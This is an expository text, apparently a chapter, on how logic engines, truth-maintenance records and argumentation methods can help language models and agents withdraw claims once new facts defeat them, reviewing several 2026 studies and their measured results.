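A system needs a record of what each claim depends on to show a user which claim no longer stands and why. In an arrangement Galitsky describes, a language model can write that record, and a separate program, a *logic engine*, can work out which claims still stand.

In the library conversation, the model might translate what it knows into three rules for an answer set solver:

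- The library is open if it is Tuesday and today is not an exception.
- Today is an exception if it is a public holiday and this branch is not exempt.
- The desk accepts returns if the library is open.

As before, "not" means the solver can't derive the statement. Each time the user mentions something relevant, the model adds a fact and the solver runs again.

| Fact added | What the solver now derives |
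|---|---|
| It is Tuesday | The library is open; the desk accepts returns |
| It is a public holiday | Today is an exception |
| This branch is exempt | The library is open; the desk accepts returns |

The model never has to infer that the holiday affects the claim about returning the book. But another program still has to compare each result with the previous one and prompt the model to report any changes to the user.

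### Writing the program and checking it

Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, built a system that works this way on written problems. It has four steps:

1. The model reads the problem and a short guide to answer set programming, then writes a program.
2. A solver called CLINGO runs the program.
3. The model reads the solver's output and replies with either UPDATE and a new program, or PASS.
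4. The cycle repeats until the model passes a program or runs out of revisions.

The instructions are the same for every kind of problem, while the researchers' earlier systems needed prompts or background rules written for each kind. A shorter guide worked better. On four sets of puzzles and planning problems, average accuracy was 61.4% with no guide, 70.0% with a 22,000-token guide and 73.1% with a 2,600-token guide.

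Ishay and Lee tested five models, none of them recent. Two of their tests involve rules with exceptions or conflicts. The question in MultiLogicNMR is whether a conclusion holds in every answer set or, in a second version, in at least one. BoardgameQA includes conflicting rules and specifies which ones take priority. The table shows average accuracy across the five models.

| Test | Model alone | First program | After corrections |
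|---|---|---|---|
| MultiLogicNMR, every answer set | 59.0% | 80.7% | 90.5% |
| MultiLogicNMR, at least one | 52.9% | 80.3% | 81.0% |
| BoardgameQA | 84.7% | 57.6% | 82.4% |

The solver helped most where a problem has several answer sets, because it can list them all. On BoardgameQA, the models were already good at applying the stated priorities, and their first programs did much worse than their direct answers. Correcting the programs recovered nearly all of that loss. Excluding DeepSeek V3, the only one of the five models without reasoning training, the system scored 92.0% on this test and the models alone scored 88.0%.

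Corrections produced only a small overall gain in the second row, but some models' scores changed a lot in both directions. On that test, o4-mini rose from 59.5% to 84.0%, while DeepSeek V3 fell from 71.0% to 55.3%, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.5% to 93.8%. The two models that got worse presumably replaced some correct programs. Like the models that researchers prompted to reconsider their maths answers, they had trouble revising only when they should.

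A model can also make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong program. Across all the tests, 5% of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted were wrong (50 of 989), compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3 (249 of 667). The solver's reasoning is reliable, but in this system the model decides whether to accept the result.

The choice of logic also matters. Ishay and Lee repeated the experiment with an SMT solver, which is good at classical logic and arithmetic but has no direct way to assume that something is false until proven true. With no guide for either system, the SMT version scored 35.8% on the first MultiLogicNMR test and the answer set version scored 92.9%. Guessing would score 33.3%. The SMT version answered "unknown" to 94.5% of those problems because it couldn't rule out the exceptions. The SMT version did better than the answer set version on logic grid puzzles, which have no default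 rules.

These tests show that a model can write rules whose conclusions would change with new facts. They don't test whether it can keep such rules up to date during a conversation, because the system receives each problem all at once and has no earlier answer to retract.

### When the facts keep changing

The program that He and colleagues built for conversations does have to handle changes. Before a reply goes out, the program can look up the claim the reply makes and follow the links to everything that claim depends on. If any of those supports is no longer accepted, the program flags the reply so that the model can try again or a person can review it. It also adds a short summary of what has changed to the model's context.

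The researchers tested whether this improves answers, using a long stream of facts in which later entries replace more than a third of the earlier ones. On questions that needed only one current fact, accuracy rose from 46–95%, depending on the model, to 94–98%. The benchmark supplied those updates in structured form. When GPT-4o had to extract every update from the raw text, the system still beat ordinary retrieval, which can present old and current facts side by side.

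A similar problem arises with *agents*, language models that carry out tasks over many sessions and store notes for later. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, a program can easily replace the address. Notes based on the old address, such as restaurant suggestions and an assumption about her commute, are harder to find because they may not mention Sydney.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, treat this explicitly as truth maintenance. Their program links each stored note to the notes that depend on it. When new evidence arrives, a language model judges which notes it directly replaces, and the program then follows the links. Instead of IN and OUT, it uses four labels:

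- *Active* notes can support current answers.
- *Needs verification* applies to a claim whose support has changed.
- *Historical only* applies to a past decision that used such a claim.
- *Superseded* applies to the note that the new evidence replaced.

The program keeps the text of every note, because the Sydney address is still the right answer to "Where did I live last year?"

On 300 questions, the full system gave 3 wrong answers, and it gave 11 without the step that follows the links, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The answering model may often have managed without the labels because it could see the new evidence itself. Each test case had only one piece of new evidence, so the test couldn't show whether a withdrawn note comes back when a later message defeats the reason against it.

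Wang and colleagues supplied the links between the old notes, so their results are little evidence of whether a model could have found those links itself. *Tether*, the system in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), has a model extract the reasons from dialogue, but the model sees only part of the stored memory when it does so, and the record can't include a reason outside that part.

A program could log which notes the model read before it wrote a new one, instead of asking the model for its reasons. But *MemShift* (2026) found that such a log only approximates what the new note depends on. A model can read a note without relying on it, and it can also rely on something it learned in training, which the log would not include.

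The program will apply the links even if they are wrong. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), which describes another memory system of this kind, warns that incorrect dependency judgements can cause both missed and unnecessary revisions. *Truth-Maintained Memory Agent* checks content before it enters the memory and stores contested content separately. These checks may keep out some false notes, but the Sydney address was true when the agent stored it.

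### The cheapest repair

When an explanation no longer fits the evidence, there may be many ways to change it. *ARGUS* (Xiao and Li, 2026) represents a model's explanation as a network of arguments that attack one another. Given new evidence, the program looks for the set of edits with the lowest total penalty that gives a chosen argument its required status. This method resembles the AGM theory, and Xiao and Li prove that it satisfies an adapted version of the theory's postulates.

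They also prove that the problem's difficulty depends on how cautious the standard of acceptance is. Under the most cautious standard they consider, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Under the bolder standards it is NP-complete or harder, so for large networks the program can search only the arguments near the one in question. On two question-answering and fact-checking benchmarks, the method improved on the best rival argumentation method by 10.3% in faithfulness and 14.5% in contestability (roughly, how open an explanation is to challenge).

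Whether the program helps with retraction, though, depends on which status it aims for. Suppose "today is a public holiday" attacks the argument "the library is open because it is Tuesday". If the program aims for the library argument to lose, it doesn't need to edit anything. If it aims for the library argument to win, one small repair is to add an attack on the holiday argument, such as "this branch ignores holidays". The program can do this without any evidence for the new attack, and the assistant then keeps a claim it should have withdrawn.

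A minimal repair limits how much of the explanation changes, but someone still has to decide which conclusion the evidence supports. *ARGORA* (2026) describes a related program that gets this decision from an outside source, such as a person or another model, and then looks for the smallest change that agrees with it. *ARGORA* doesn't claim that the program guarantees factual correctness without external evidence.

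### Ninety-two contradictions and no retractions

All these systems use a model to translate text into claims, then reason about the claims without it. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) instead have the logic engine query the model during reasoning. The engine checks separately whether the model can verify each simple claim and whether the model can refute it. The model may answer yes to both questions or no to both.

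The researchers tried this on a small set of 28 general rules about medicines and 200 facts about particular drugs. They deliberately made some of the rules false, including one that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive. The engine used these 228 statements to infer another 712, such as that Valium is not addictive, and GPT-4o checked each one.

The engine found 92 contradictions. For example, the rules implied that 25 opioids were non-addictive and that 11 beta-blockers were safe for people with asthma, but GPT-4o refuted all of these claims. Because the engine uses a paraconsistent logic, the contradictions didn't affect its conclusions about other matters. The logical inferences took six milliseconds, and GPT-4o's checks took most of the test's 13 minutes.

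But the engine doesn't withdraw anything. "Valium is not addictive" remains in the collection beside its refutation, with a note that the two conflict, and any rule about non-addictive drugs can still use it. Allen and colleagues intend this because they regard such a conflict as an accurate record of what the sources say, not an error to repair. If there is reason to think one of the model's stored verdicts is out of date, their program can discard it and ask the model again. They leave truth maintenance to future work.

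An adaptive logic would help here. Suppose the collection also contained the rule that any non-addictive sedative is suitable for long-term use. The engine would infer that Valium is suitable, and that conclusion would stand unless GPT-4o also refuted it.

To add marking, we could treat the other rules as sources that are presumed right, as with the caretaker's statement about the safe. There are then three abnormalities. N means that the rules are wrong about whether Valium is addictive, S means that they are wrong about whether it is a sedative, and M means that the model is wrong about whether it is addictive. When the model refutes the claim, the proof gains the line "N or M". If a pharmacist then confirms that the rules are wrong about whether Valium is addictive, the proof gains N alone.

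| Claim | Condition | Before the model's check | After it | After the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valium is a benzodiazepine | ∅ | IN | IN | IN |
| Valium is a sedative | {S} | IN | IN | IN |
| Valium is not addictive | {N} | IN | **OUT** | **OUT** |
| Valium is suitable for long-term use | {N, S} | IN | **OUT** | **OUT** |
| Valium is addictive | {M} | – | **OUT** | IN |

Under the Reliability strategy, the disagreement suspends both claims about addiction, along with the advice that depended on the first. The pharmacist's answer then restores the second claim. If she had agreed with the rules, her answer would have restored the first claim and the advice instead.

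This is only a sketch, and in practice it might withdraw too much. In another of Allen and colleagues' tests, on short factual claims, Llama models labeled the claim both verifiable and refutable 52.9% of the time. A marking rule that accepted every such refutation would suspend more than half the claims. The approach would need a more consistent model, or a rule for when a refutation is strong enough to count.

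None of the systems described here uses an adaptive logic to mark a language model's claims. The system by He and colleagues comes closest, but it never reinstates a claim.

### What the model leaves out

He and colleagues prove that their program finds exactly the claims with a *recorded* path of dependence on a withdrawn premise. The main objection to using a logic engine is that this guarantee covers only what has been recorded. If the model writes "the library is open if it is Tuesday" and leaves out the exception for Christmas Day, the engine will validly infer that the library is open when Christmas falls on a Tuesday. The same kind of error occurs if the rule allows for exceptions but the model fails to translate "water is coming through the ceiling" as a possible one. Users may trust the wrong answer more because a solver produced it.

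The usual reply is that people can at least inspect the errors, because they can read a rule but not a model's weights. Some evidence supports this. All 25 contradictions about opioids pointed to the same false conclusion, so a pharmacist who looked at the list could trace them to their source instead of correcting the drugs one at a time.

*PHISHREV+* (Sen, Ray and Chakrabarti, 2026) tested retraction outside language models, using answer set rules to withdraw warnings issued by four programs that detect fraudulent websites. False alarms fell only slightly, from 41 to 39 for one program and by one for each of the other three, and the programs missed no additional frauds. A plain list of if-then instructions gave identical results, but the solver also produced a derivation showing which rule had withdrawn the warning and why.

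The failures Ishay and Lee report show how much inspection might achieve. After corrections, the four reasoning models still had 258 wrong programs across three sets of puzzles.

| What happened | Programs | Does the solver's output reveal a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The program didn't compile | 18 | Yes |
| It ran out of time | 9 | Yes |
| It had no answer set | 104 | Yes, but with little sign of where |
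| It gave a wrong answer | 127 | No |

About half of the failures could therefore be detected without knowing the right answer. In the other half, the solver drew valid conclusions from an incorrect program. Comparing the program or its answer with the puzzle could still have revealed these errors, but the model had a chance to make that comparison and missed them.

In conversation, the share of silent errors would probably be larger. A puzzle is supposed to have a solution, so a program without one must be wrong, but a program that omits the public holiday exception still runs. A missing rule is also harder to spot than a false one, and Allen and colleagues planted only false rules. Their engine also relied on GPT-4o having some information about the drugs. It could refute a claim about Valium, but the researchers point out that a model can neither verify nor refute a claim about "compound7".

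A program can do more about one kind of omission than the other. It can handle many unstated presumptions by automatically adding "unless this case is an exception" to every rule of thumb, much as the conditional rule adds a condition in an adaptive proof.

A missed defeater is harder, because someone has to recognise that the water matters. *TRACE* (2026), which covers memory shared between several agents, splits this task into two steps. The first proposes many pairs of an old statement and a later observation that might undermine it. The second checks whether the old statement in each pair could still hold. For instance, a conversation about trains shouldn't cancel an itinerary, but a change of destination should cancel recommendations for the old one. This lets the system search widely without withdrawing every statement it flags. Both steps rely on a model's judgement, though, and *TRACE*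 acknowledges that they may not find every implicit dependency.

He and colleagues' program also flags any reply whose claim has no record, so a claim that the model forgot to translate gets a second look. However, a claim with a record but a missing link still passes. For example, "the library is open" would pass if the record contained only the fact that it was Tuesday.
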